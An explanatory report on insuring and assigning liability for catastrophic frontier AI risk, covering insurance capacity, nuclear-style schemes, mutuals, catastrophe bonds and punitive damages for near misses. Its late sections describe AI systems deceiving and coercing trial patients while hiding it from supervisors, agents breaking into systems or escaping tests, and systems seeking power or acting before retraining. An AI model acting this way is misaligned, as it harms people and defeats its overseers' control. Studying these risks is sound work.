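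A developer can combine policies from several insurers. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That would pay 1.5% of the damages from a $20 billion disaster, though OpenAI may have bought more cover since then. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly considered captives, which would mean insuring themselves with their own money.

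These figures are far below the $10 billion and $20 billion that Weil and Trout estimated insurers could cover, in principle, at most. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." If a law required $20 billion of cover tomorrow, a developer would need 400 policies of $50 million each. The law would amount to a ban unless developers could insure themselves or set up the jointly owned insurer that Trout proposes.

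Anthropic appears to have enough money to pay for a $20 billion disaster without insurance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's figures for June 30, 2026: $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. But Anthropic has also committed to spending around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. If a disaster ruined the company, its cloud suppliers would compete with victims for whatever money was left.

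For a company with $131.7 billion, a $50 million policy provides very little protection. It may be most useful for showing investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the company's models. But an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has little reason to examine them thoroughly. If better testing cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it would reduce expected harm by $100 million a year but reduce the insurer's expected payouts by only $250,000 a year.

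### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus (Form S-1) for its planned share offering, filed on October 26, 2026, includes the risk that the company's "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient," as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Nearly a third of the prospectus's 335 pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

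In passages in the National Law Review, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It also says it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all, and could suffer large uninsured losses.

Companies going public usually list every risk they can think of, partly because shareholders could sue over one they left out. The word "may" is also not an admission that the cover doesn't exist. But the warning agrees with what brokers and insurers say. Aon's Kevin Kalinich, for instance, has said that the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for developers of frontier models. According to Sellers, the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse someone else's losses without limit.

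### Why insurers find AI difficult

Insurers judge new risks with nine criteria that Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re published in 1982. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025. According to CSIS's account, AI passed only one criterion without difficulty and failed three outright: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the difference between what the customer and the insurer know.

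CSIS illustrates how unpredictable the average loss is with cases ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This range exaggerates the problem because the cases involve different kinds of harm. In one of them, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who impersonated its executives with AI-generated video. An insurer could price fraud, copyright and chatbot errors separately, but it would then have even fewer past cases of each.

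Lawsuits provide insurers with some data. The number of US lawsuits involving generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo. But nearly a quarter of the cases were patent and copyright disputes, and insurers can't use those to estimate how often an AI agent will break into a power company.

What an insurer learns about a model can soon be out of date, because the developer may replace the model several times during a one-year policy. Sensible precautions can also make a model harder to insure by preventing insurers from examining it. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking skills. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions, together with public tests that the best models have already mastered, leave insurers unable to evaluate frontier models.

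Coverage is also uncertain because the law on who is liable is unsettled and because insurers and customers can disagree about what a policy means. For example, coverage under some cyber policies depends on the actions of a "user." If that means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover an AI agent that acts on its own.

### When a thousand customers fail together

Insurers' most serious difficulty may be that thousands of businesses rely on the same few models. Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses caused by one AI provider's mistake.

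Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $10 million limit, and each customer has a 1% chance per year of claiming the full amount. In the first case, the customers use unrelated systems that fail independently. In the second, they all use one model, which fails for all of them or none.

| | 1,000 independent customers | 1,000 customers on one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average yearly claims | $100 million | $100 million |
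| Typical year | About 10 claims | No claims |
| Chance that claims exceed $200 million | Less than 0.2% | 1% |
| Claims in the year the model fails | Does not apply | $10 billion |
| Money needed to pay every claim in 99.8% of years | $200 million | $10 billion |

When customers' losses are independent, low claims from some mostly offset high claims from others, so the insurer can pay its claims with $200 million. If the customers all use the same model, the insurer needs 50 times as much, even though average claims are the same. An insurer with only $200 million would pay its customers two cents for each dollar it owed if that model failed.

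Holding that much money in reserve is expensive. Suppose fair premiums bring in $100 million, and investors put up the rest and want 8% a year for risking it. In the first case, they provide $100 million and want $8 million a year, which raises the premium from $100,000 to $108,000 per customer. In the second, they provide $9.9 billion and want $792 million a year, which raises the premium to $892,000. Many customers would refuse to pay that for a policy that pays out $100,000 a year on average.

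Past claims may not reveal the danger. Suppose instead that each customer has a 0.9% chance per year of a separate failure, and the shared model has a 0.1% chance per year of failing for everyone. Average claims barely change, but there is a 99% chance that the shared failure won't happen in the next ten years. Until it happens, the insurer's records would look much like those of an insurer whose customers' failures are independent.

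An insurer can protect itself by limiting how many customers it covers who use the same model. If it spread the 1,000 policies evenly over 50 models that failed independently, it would need $600 million instead of $10 billion to pay every claim in 99.8% of years. But only a few companies make the models most businesses use. Passing the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers, helps less than usual because other insurers will be passing them the same risk.

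Real failures would be less uniform than this, because customers use a model for different tasks and add their own safeguards. Insurers also already face a less extreme version of this problem with ordinary software. It can fail at many companies at once, as it did in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, and insurers still sell cyber cover.

### Will AI follow cyber insurance?

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted." Insurers are already paying some AI claims under ordinary policies, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber risks. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, had narrow coverage and very low limits. Over the next two decades, ISO removed digital losses from general liability policies while specialist insurers expanded. Major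 breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave these insurers the data to price policies better, and American businesses came to spend several billion dollars a year on cyber cover.

In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Insurers have started to sell such policies without government help.

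When ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance, but Rosanes finds no equivalent replacement for AI in the ordinary state-regulated market. Cyber insurance also took about 20 years to mature and, in Schwarcz and Wolff's view, didn't make customers much more secure. The optimists are probably right about everyday mistakes by chatbots and agents, which will soon produce plenty of claims to study. Their argument is weaker for a disaster at a frontier developer, because limits would have to grow 400-fold to reach $20 billion and insurers can't wait for a series of catastrophes to learn what to charge.

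### The CSIS proposals

The CSIS paper makes four recommendations, mainly to stop a shortage of insurance from slowing AI adoption. It claims that many businesses effectively can't do what they can't insure. This claim is doubtful for the richest developers, which have released models for years with little insurance.

The paper proposes starting with a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report minor incidents anonymously and with some protection from punishment, as pilots do, while a new law would require them to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. Insurers badly need this information. The paper also suggests protecting the reports from discovery, the process through which people who sue a company obtain its documents. This would encourage honest reporting, but victims could lose evidence they need to hold a developer liable. A better law might protect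 the report but leave the underlying test records available to courts.

Second, state insurance regulators would form a working group with federal agencies. They would recommend limits on overly broad exclusions, identify which AI losses American businesses can't insure, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2019. CSIS accepts that some insurers would respond by adding exclusions, but businesses would at least know about the gaps before something went wrong.

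The paper also recommends licensing independent organisations to verify how safely companies use AI, and developing common standards for them to apply. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the research. Weil objects that developers would choose lenient verifiers. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers, that Connecticut's law and an Ohio bill bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that an insurer relying on their work would still have its own money at risk. The last point is convincing only for losses the insurer would pay, and under a $50 million policy it would pay at most $50 million of a $20 billion disaster.

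Finally, Congress would prepare a plan for losses too large for private insurers, but wait for better data before putting it into effect. CSIS cites a sketch by AIUC and co-authors from insurers and AI developers. Under that sketch, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-financed fund would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. According to the paper, this plan would cost nothing if the optimists were right and it was never needed.

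But a guarantee can change behaviour even if it never pays out. If the developer in the running example expected to bear only the first $500 million of a $20 billion disaster, it would act like a company with few assets and take no care, unless carelessness steeply raised its insurance premiums or its payments into the industry fund.

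## How have other industries paid for disasters, and could AI do the same?

In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because an accident could do more damage than they could pay for. Insurers were just as wary. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made insurance compulsory and limited what the industry could owe. Several proposals for AI borrow from the act.

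### How the nuclear scheme works

A reactor operator first has to buy private insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) puts this first layer at $50 million to $65 million in 1957. Insurers pooled their money to provide it through a syndicate that is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

A second layer pays for damage above the private cover. Under the original Act, the federal government guaranteed this layer through the Atomic Energy Commission, but operators later became responsible for it. The blogger Reddy explains that after a major accident at any plant, every licensed operator owes an extra premium, whether or not it was involved.

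The Act also caps companies' liability at what Kierans and colleagues describe as the maximum insurance available to the nuclear industry. If the damage exceeds the cap, victims depend on the government for the rest.

Finally, the operator's liability is what Trout (2024) calls "strict" and "exclusive" in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. "Strict" means that the operator gives up most defences based on its own carefulness or the victim's conduct. "Exclusive" means that only the operator is liable, so victims don't have to work out which contractor made the mistake, and the operator's cover pays even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the leak.

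According to Kierans and colleagues, an operator also remains liable for harm caused by a third party if the operator failed to take adequate security measures. The AI equivalent would be a developer whose poor security let thieves steal a model's weights.

### Inspectors from the insurer and the industry

ANI's nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants it insures. Each plant gets an "Engineering Rating Factor," which affects its premium, so a badly run plant pays more. ANI also sends operators its inspection reports and recommendations. Trout notes that ANI has a monopoly on some of the compulsory cover, so it can give advice without worrying that a customer will take it and then switch to a cheaper insurer.

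The nuclear industry has a second set of inspectors at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which operators set up partly because another company's negligence could cost them money. An example with invented figures illustrates why they needed to act together. Suppose there are 50 operators with one plant each, every plant has a 0.1% chance of an accident each year, and an accident costs each of the other 49 operators $100 million. Inspections costing $1 million a year per plant would halve the risk. An operator that paid to inspect another's plant would save only $50,000 a year in expected costs, so it would have no financial reason to do so alone. But all 49 together would save $2.45 million, more than twice the cost of the inspections.

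This is the same free-rider problem that the rivals of a reckless AI developer would face under shared residual liability. The nuclear industry solved it by making INPO membership hard to avoid. Many operators insure with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual they own, which requires its members to join INPO.

INPO can also escalate when an operator ignores its warnings. In one case, it shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer then lost their jobs.

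Trout considers this record a success, but the evidence comes from case studies. Nobody can compare insured American reactors with uninsured ones, because every operator has to buy insurance. The operators also had a powerful regulator watching them and feared stricter rules if they failed. Rees's history of INPO, on which Trout relies, dates the transformation of nuclear safety from the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Price-Anderson was 22 years old by then, so compulsory insurance alone can't explain the change.

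Inspections can also become a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, people in Japan's nuclear industry followed the required procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

A cap on liability leaves someone else to bear any harm above the cap. The table applies a $10 billion cap to the developer whose model could cause a $20 billion disaster. This example assumes that the developer must insure up to the cap and that the insurer can see how careful the developer is.

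| Level of care | Developer's yearly cost, including care and premium | Expected yearly harm above the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $200 million | $200 million |
| Standard | $150 million | $100 million |
| High | $190 million | $40 million |

The last column shows a subsidy from potential victims, or from taxpayers if the government compensates the victims. Unlike a fixed cash grant, the subsidy is largest for the most careless company. It also leads the developer to choose standard care, whereas a fully insured developer without a cap would choose high care.

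Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits liability, so the cap should be compared with what companies could actually pay. In this example, a developer with $2 billion and no insurance takes no care. With a $10 billion cap and compulsory insurance, it takes standard care, which is a large improvement. He would therefore set the cap well above what the companies could pay themselves.

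That reasoning is weaker for the richest developers. A company with $20 billion of its own would have been very careful without any scheme, so the cap makes it less careful. A $10 billion cap would spare a company as rich as Anthropic from paying damages it could afford.

Trout doubts that raising a cap far above about $200 billion would make companies more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less. His view rests on a guess about which precautions are available. Suppose a disaster could cost $1 trillion, and a precaution costing $1 billion a year would cut its yearly chance from 0.4% to 0.2%. The precaution would prevent $2 billion a year in expected harm. But with a $200 billion cap, the developer would skip it, because it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $400 million a year.

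He also argues that premiums should be kept affordable because AI benefits people who don't pay for it. He is in effect accepting that the cap is a subsidy and arguing that the industry deserves one. But unlike the cap, a direct subsidy for useful research wouldn't grow with the danger.

Kierans and colleagues think a liability cap could also reward companies that adopt rigorous safety standards. Companies would then have to earn the protection, but the scheme would have the same weakness as Ball's certificates if the standards were too low.

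### Oil spills, vaccines and terrorism

The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. An oil company that maintains its equipment well pays the same tax per barrel as one that doesn't. Trout expects such funds to produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and thinks they make sense only alongside strict regulation.

The tax does have some effect on behaviour, because a company that handles less oil pays less. An AI fund that charged developers for each unit of computing power would likewise make the largest training runs more expensive. But the levy would have the same defect as Michigan's fuel tank fund, because a developer couldn't lower its bill by testing its models or securing its servers. It would discourage careful and careless projects equally.

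During the COVID-19 pandemic, the vaccine-sharing programme Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up schemes to compensate people injured by the vaccines. Tran reports that claimants didn't have to prove anyone was at fault, which made payment faster and more predictable than a lawsuit. The schemes also covered people in war zones and in countries with weak courts. Manufacturers benefited too, because the prospect of lawsuits in dozens of countries could have slowed production.

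No-fault compensation helps victims, but it also removes the part of a lawsuit that examines what the company did. Someone else then has to make sure the product is safe. For vaccines, regulators did that by requiring trials before approval. A no-fault fund for AI victims would lack this safeguard if developers could release models without approval.

A fund could pay victims immediately and then recover the money from the company responsible. Victims wouldn't have to wait for the court case, and the expectation of paying would still deter a solvent company. Superfund similarly combined a fund with liability.

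The US government's terrorism insurance programme supports private insurers when losses are very large, but doesn't replace them. According to an article in AI Frontiers, an online publication about AI policy, insurers keep part of the losses, so they have a reason to price the risk correctly.

The programme also tackles the lack of past claims, one of the main obstacles to insuring AI. Each year since 2016, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office has used a request known as a data call to ask insurers how much they would lose in a detailed imaginary event, such as a bombing or a cyberattack on cloud providers and data centres. In an AI version, officials could ask insurers what they would owe if one widely used model failed at thousands of companies on the same day. The answers would show which insurers had promised more than they could pay, though not how likely such a failure was.

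### Collecting the money before or after a disaster

A government can collect money for victims in advance, or it can wait for a disaster and then decide who should pay. Price-Anderson's second layer is a compromise, because operators know in advance that they will owe a contribution but pay it only after an accident.

Collecting money before a disaster is safest for victims but most expensive for companies. If five developers had to contribute equally to a $20 billion fund, each would put in $4 billion. If each could earn five percentage points more a year by investing that money in its own business than the fund earns, the fund would cost each developer $200 million a year, even if no disaster happened.

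Promised contributions avoid that cost, but, as with shared residual liability, the companies may not have the money when payment is due. This risk is smaller in electricity than in AI, because after an accident at one power station people still need electricity from the others, unless the government shuts them down.

If the government waits until after a disaster to decide who pays, its decision can make companies more careful beforehand only if they expect it. They might expect a new tax on the whole industry, which careful developers would also have to pay, or a public bailout, which would make them less careful. The Supreme Court's *Eastern Enterprises* ruling also makes it risky to bill companies that have already left the industry.

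A rule made in advance can avoid these problems, even if no money changes hands. To deter carelessness, the rule most needs to establish who will pay and make careless companies pay more.

### A Price-Anderson Act for AI

Trout (2024) proposes making the developers of frontier models strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses." A statute could define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Developers would have to carry insurance for this liability.

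The definition includes events that did little damage. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face might qualify if a court thought the same failure could easily have led to a catastrophe. Hugging Face could then recover its losses without proving negligence. But the parties could dispute whether an event "easily could have" led to a catastrophe, and an insurer would want to know in advance which events it was covering.

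Trout wants exclusive liability partly because insurers have limited money to commit. Suppose victims of a $2 billion disaster could sue the developer, its cloud provider and the bank that deployed the model, and each bought $2 billion of cover. Insurers might have to set aside money for $6 billion of policies, although the victims lost only $2 billion. If only the developer could be liable, one $2 billion policy would be enough.

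However, the bank would have less reason to supervise its AI system. Trout replies that customers can do less to prevent accidents as models become more autonomous, and cites economic research that usually finds developers best placed to prevent harm. This argument is more convincing when an agent escapes during its developer's own tests than when a bank gives an agent access to every account.

His 2025 article estimates what insurers would do if a law required frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. Based on conversations with insurers, he thinks a few might sell policies of up to a few hundred million dollars for about 6% to 10% of the limit each year. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. A $300 million policy would cost between $18 million and $30 million a year. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 1%, a fair premium would be only $3 million,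 so most of the price would reflect how little insurers know about the risk.

Unlike Weil, Trout doesn't welcome such a refusal. He calls a complete halt to AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory." If developers didn't set up the jointly owned insurer he prefers, he would make insurance companies join a pool like ANI.

### An insurer owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and spread the cost of safety research among them. According to the article, most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, so no expert establishes what went wrong. A mutual would have a reason to investigate, because it pays the claims.

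*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city consisted largely of closely packed wooden houses. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and improved the firefighters' equipment. Kvist co-founded Trout's employer, so he has the same commercial interest in AI insurance as Trout.

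Mutuals have several advantages over ordinary insurers. Members can judge one another's precautions better than an outsider can, and have a reason to because they pay one another's claims. A mutual also returns its surplus to its members, so they benefit from fewer accidents. Trout found that even critics of regulation by insurance accept that mutuals can reduce losses. Most of the best examples of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals.

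Raising enough money is a harder problem, because there are only a few frontier developers to share a loss, whereas the owners of thousands of Philadelphia houses could share the cost of one fire. Suppose five developers form a mutual, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a $20 billion disaster. Expected claims are $1 billion a year, or $200 million per member. If each member pays that amount, the mutual needs 20 years to save $20 billion, and the chance of at least one disaster in that time is about 63%. The mutual would therefore need outside reinsurance, or the right to collect more money from its members after a disaster, as the nuclear scheme can.

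Competition is another difficulty. Trout suggests that AI companies could lend engineers to their mutual, as nuclear companies do. But American utilities have often served separate regions, so an engineer from one could inspect another's reactor without giving their employer a competitive advantage. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods might learn things worth far more than any saving on premiums. The mutual would probably have to hire permanent inspectors, pay them well, and bar them from joining a member company for a long time after they leave.

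A mutual's members could also agree to be lenient with one another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed NEIL and INPO, and Trout lists the constant threat of government action among the reasons that self-regulation worked. He also acknowledges that a successful mutual could persuade a government to let its own expertise decline. The government would then be unable to tell if the mutual became lenient.

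Developers have had little reason to form a mutual so far, because no law makes them buy this kind of cover. Compulsory insurance with a ban on captives could give them a reason to. So could Friedman's shared residual liability, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could take the place of insurers. When a reinsurer wants protection against a hurricane in Florida, it can sell a catastrophe bond. Investors pay for the bond upfront, and a separate company holds the money in safe assets. The investors receive a high yearly payment, called a coupon. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which the company pays out to cover the losses.

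AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue such bonds. It assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year, and would demand a coupon that covers this loss plus four to six times as much for taking an unfamiliar risk. The coupon would therefore be 10% to 14% of the money invested.

Suppose a developer issues a three-year bond for $100 million with a 12% coupon. The table shows three possible outcomes, excluding interest on the safe assets.

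| What happens | Total coupons the developer pays | Money for damages | Money investors get back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disaster in three years | $36 million | None | $100 million |
| A disaster at the end of year 2 causes $60 million in damages | $24 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| A disaster at the end of year 2 causes $20 billion in damages | $24 million | $100 million | None |

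A compensation fund that is paid for in advance helps victims mainly because the money is already set aside and doesn't belong to the developer. Victims can collect it even if the developer goes bankrupt or an insurer has promised more than it can pay.

The amounts are small, however. The article estimates that five leading developers might each pay about $10 million a year, which would support between $350 million and $500 million of bonds. Even $500 million would cover only 2.5% of the damages from a $20 billion disaster. According to the article, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if governments required the bonds and investors gained confidence in them.

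To reward safety, each developer's coupon would depend on a "Catastrophic Risk Index" that independent organisations would compile from tests and audits. If a good score lowered the coupon from 14% to 10%, a developer with $100 million of bonds would save $4 million a year. In the running example, moving from standard to high care costs another $100 million a year, which the discount would cover only if the developer had at least $2.5 billion of bonds. At the proposed starting size, the index would therefore reward only cheap precautions. It could still be useful if regulators or customers considered it.

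Deciding what should release the money is also difficult. If payment depends on a court awarding damages, victims may wait years. Payment could instead depend on something measurable, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power. That would be much faster, but the event might happen without hurting anyone. The developer could then receive $100 million for a failure that had cost it almost nothing, which would weaken its incentive to prevent the next one. The article suggests that a neutral party hold the money in escrow once the measurable event happens, and release it after a court confirms liability. This protects against payments for harmless failures, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

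A third option is to pay when AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a certain total. Victims wouldn't have to prove which model was responsible, but each developer would bear less of the cost of its own carelessness.

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably cause technology shares to crash, so investors would lose money on AI catastrophe bonds just when their other investments were falling. The article argues that they could offset this by betting against technology shares. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest AI is riskier than developers or regulators assumed. But investors might also stay away because they didn't trust the index or couldn't tell when they would lose their money.

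### Should the government pay for the largest losses?

All of these schemes run out of money at some point. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers: compulsory insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool, and federal reinsurance for the rarest and worst events. The pool would pay for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, unlike the much larger industry fund in the sketch cited by CSIS. Some people in the industry have also called for a government backstop, according to Hindustan Times. No government appears to have created a compensation fund for AI disasters yet.

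Tran objects to public backing mainly because the companies would keep the profits while the public took the losses. Governments backed vaccines because delay would have led to deaths, and nuclear power because they wanted the electricity. Private companies develop most AI for commercial gain, so the case for public money is weaker. Tran finds more support among scholars for public backing when the government takes part in the risky activity, for example by deploying a system.

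The government could charge developers for a backstop according to how much risk they create, which would work like a tax on risk. If the charge were flat or too low, the backstop would make companies less careful. Trout thinks how to set the charge needs more research, since the government would have to price risks that insurers had refused to cover. The same difficulty affects proposals to charge developers a fee for the risk of human extinction.

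### Are AI models enough like reactors?

In some respects, frontier AI suits a scheme like the nuclear industry's. A few well-known companies train the most capable models, and a catastrophe could cost more than any of them could pay. The closest parallel to a reactor accident is a developer's own agents escaping from a test, where it is also fairly clear who should pay.

But compulsory insurance is easy to enforce on reactor operators, because they need a licence and regulators can withhold it from any operator that doesn't buy insurance. American AI developers don't need a federal licence to train a model, so regulators would need another way to stop a developer that refused to buy insurance or left its mutual after a dispute.

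Reactors also stay in one place and change slowly. An ANI engineer can check a pump at a plant and expect to find the same pump there next year. An AI developer may replace its model several times a year, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy it. A rating based on an inspection could therefore be useless within months.

AI accidents are also harder to identify than nuclear ones. Instruments can usually locate the source of a radiation leak. Tran points out that other companies adapt AI models and build them into products in many countries, so a fault in the original model can cause harm far from the developer, in ways that are hard to trace. A scheme for "Critical AI Occurrences", like an ordinary lawsuit, can't help people who don't know that AI was involved.

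The political bargain would also be different for AI. In 1957, Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability because companies wouldn't invest without that protection. AI developers have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars with no cap on their liability, so the public doesn't need to offer one to get the technology built. A legislature that grants a cap anyway could ask for a lot in return, including inspections and insurance that can't exclude the worst disasters.

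## Can developers be charged for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue?

A developer would never pay for an AI disaster that killed most of the people who could sue over it or left no court to hear them, so the prospect of liability gives the developer no reason to prevent such a disaster. Compulsory insurance doesn't solve this problem, because a disaster that would lead to no claims adds nothing to the premium, however likely it is.

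Even a catastrophe far short of extinction could cause more harm than a developer can pay for. Weil writes in Noema that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer could not pay the additional damages for anything worse.

An extinction would kill a developer's own staff too, but they would lose far less than everyone else combined. In Filan's interview, Weil imagines a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. At the value American regulators put on a life, about $10 million, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them has an expected cost of $80 billion. The bet is bad for the world because that cost exceeds the company's expected profit of $50 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the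 bet is still excellent for its owners, since their own expected loss is only $1 million.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the court would award the victims their actual losses plus punitive damages. It would base the punitive damages on the uninsurable risk of catastrophe the developer took, even though the catastrophe never happened.

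Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each patient would therefore receive a hundredth of that, $20 million, in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

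The patients in this example share the $2 billion equally. For other cases, Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*).

*N* is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct, which is $2 billion in the clinical trial. *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *CT* is the total compensable harm that the developer could expect to cause. The first fraction therefore gives larger shares to plaintiffs with larger losses.

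The second fraction depends on how closely each injury is linked to the larger risk. *EP* is an elasticity, the percentage cut in the uninsurable risk divided by the percentage cut in the plaintiff's expected injury. If precautions halve both, the elasticity is 1. If they halve the expected injury but cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. *EA* is the average elasticity for all the payable harms.

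Suppose the system deceived 50 of the patients and gave the other 50 the wrong dose because it misread a table. Preventing the deception would also do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, so its elasticity is 0.9. Preventing the misreading would do little, so its elasticity is 0.1, and the average is 0.5. The deceived patients would receive $36 million each and the others $4 million each. The total is still $2 billion, but the developer now pays most of it for the deception, which is the failure it most needs to fix.

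### What each near miss would cost

The clinical trial example understates how large the awards would usually have to be, because it treats the near miss as certain. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, which is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. If a related near miss has a 2% chance each year, punitive damages for it would have to be $50 billion for the developer to expect to pay $1 billion a year.

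The formula produces this figure only if *CT* is the harm that the developer should have expected beforehand, which is how Weil defines it. If the near miss does $10 million of harm, the expected harm is $200,000 a year, so the victims' losses are 50 times *CT* and their punitive damages add up to 50 times *N*. But he also says that estimating *CT* means working out how much harm the system has done. On that reading, the victims would share only $1 billion, and the developer would expect to pay $20 million a year. A statute would need to specify which definition applies.

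Few developers could pay $50 billion. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would have covered it in June 2026, if its cloud suppliers didn't claim the money first. A developer's expected yearly payment is the smaller of *N* and *m* × *w*, where *m* is the yearly chance of a near miss and *w* is the most the developer can pay. The table shows this payment for the $1 billion risk.

| Yearly chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed | Expected yearly payment if the developer can pay $50 billion | Expected yearly payment if it can pay $5 billion |
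| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 2% | $50 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $50 million | $5 million |

The scheme therefore needs its own insurance. Charging for near misses reduces the bill from $1 trillion to $50 billion, but the largest specialist AI policies on sale pay about $50 million. Some states, including California and New York, also bar companies from insuring against punitive damages, so their legislatures would have to change that rule.

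Weil assumed in his paper that insurers might cover losses of up to $1 trillion, a hundred times the limit he described to Filan. He suggests starting with a low threshold and letting developers prove that they can insure more. If a developer bought $100 billion of cover, ordinary damages would compensate for harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would count towards *N*.

### When no near miss comes first

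As Weil concedes, his mechanism fails if smaller accidents are unlikely. An AI system might, for example, behave well until it can do irreversible damage.

He does think near misses are likely for many systems, partly because a dangerous system may have narrow goals. The system in the clinical trial might care only about finishing the trial, and not mind that people would later discover what it had done. Another system might try to seize power and fail, for example if it scammed people online to raise money and its developer then shut it down.

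Filan worries that the most capable systems would either be harmless or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answers that a system with bad intentions may act early and fail, because if it waits until it is stronger, its developer may retrain it and change its goals. He adds that even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different version might, so a developer choosing between designs would still have a reason to be careful.

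The expectation of liability can influence developers even if no accidents happen, but somebody has to believe that near misses are reasonably likely. When nobody does, as in the last row of the table, even a developer with $50 billion would expect to pay only a twentieth of the harm it risks. Compulsory insurance wouldn't correct this if insurers expected no claims either.

### Preventing the small accident and leaving the large risk

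A developer could also respond by making near misses rarer without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might add a filter that catches a model's clumsier lies but leaves its tendency to deceive intact.

The formula guards against some of this. Suppose such a filter costs $10 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a near miss from 2% to 1%, but doesn't affect the chance of a catastrophe. The formula would then set punitive damages at $100 billion per near miss. A developer that could pay this would still expect to pay $1 billion a year, so the filter would save it nothing. But if a developer had only $50 billion, its expected payment would fall to $500 million a year, so it would buy the filter. A better filter that eliminated near misses altogether would save either developer the whole $1 billion a year, an exception Weil acknowledges.

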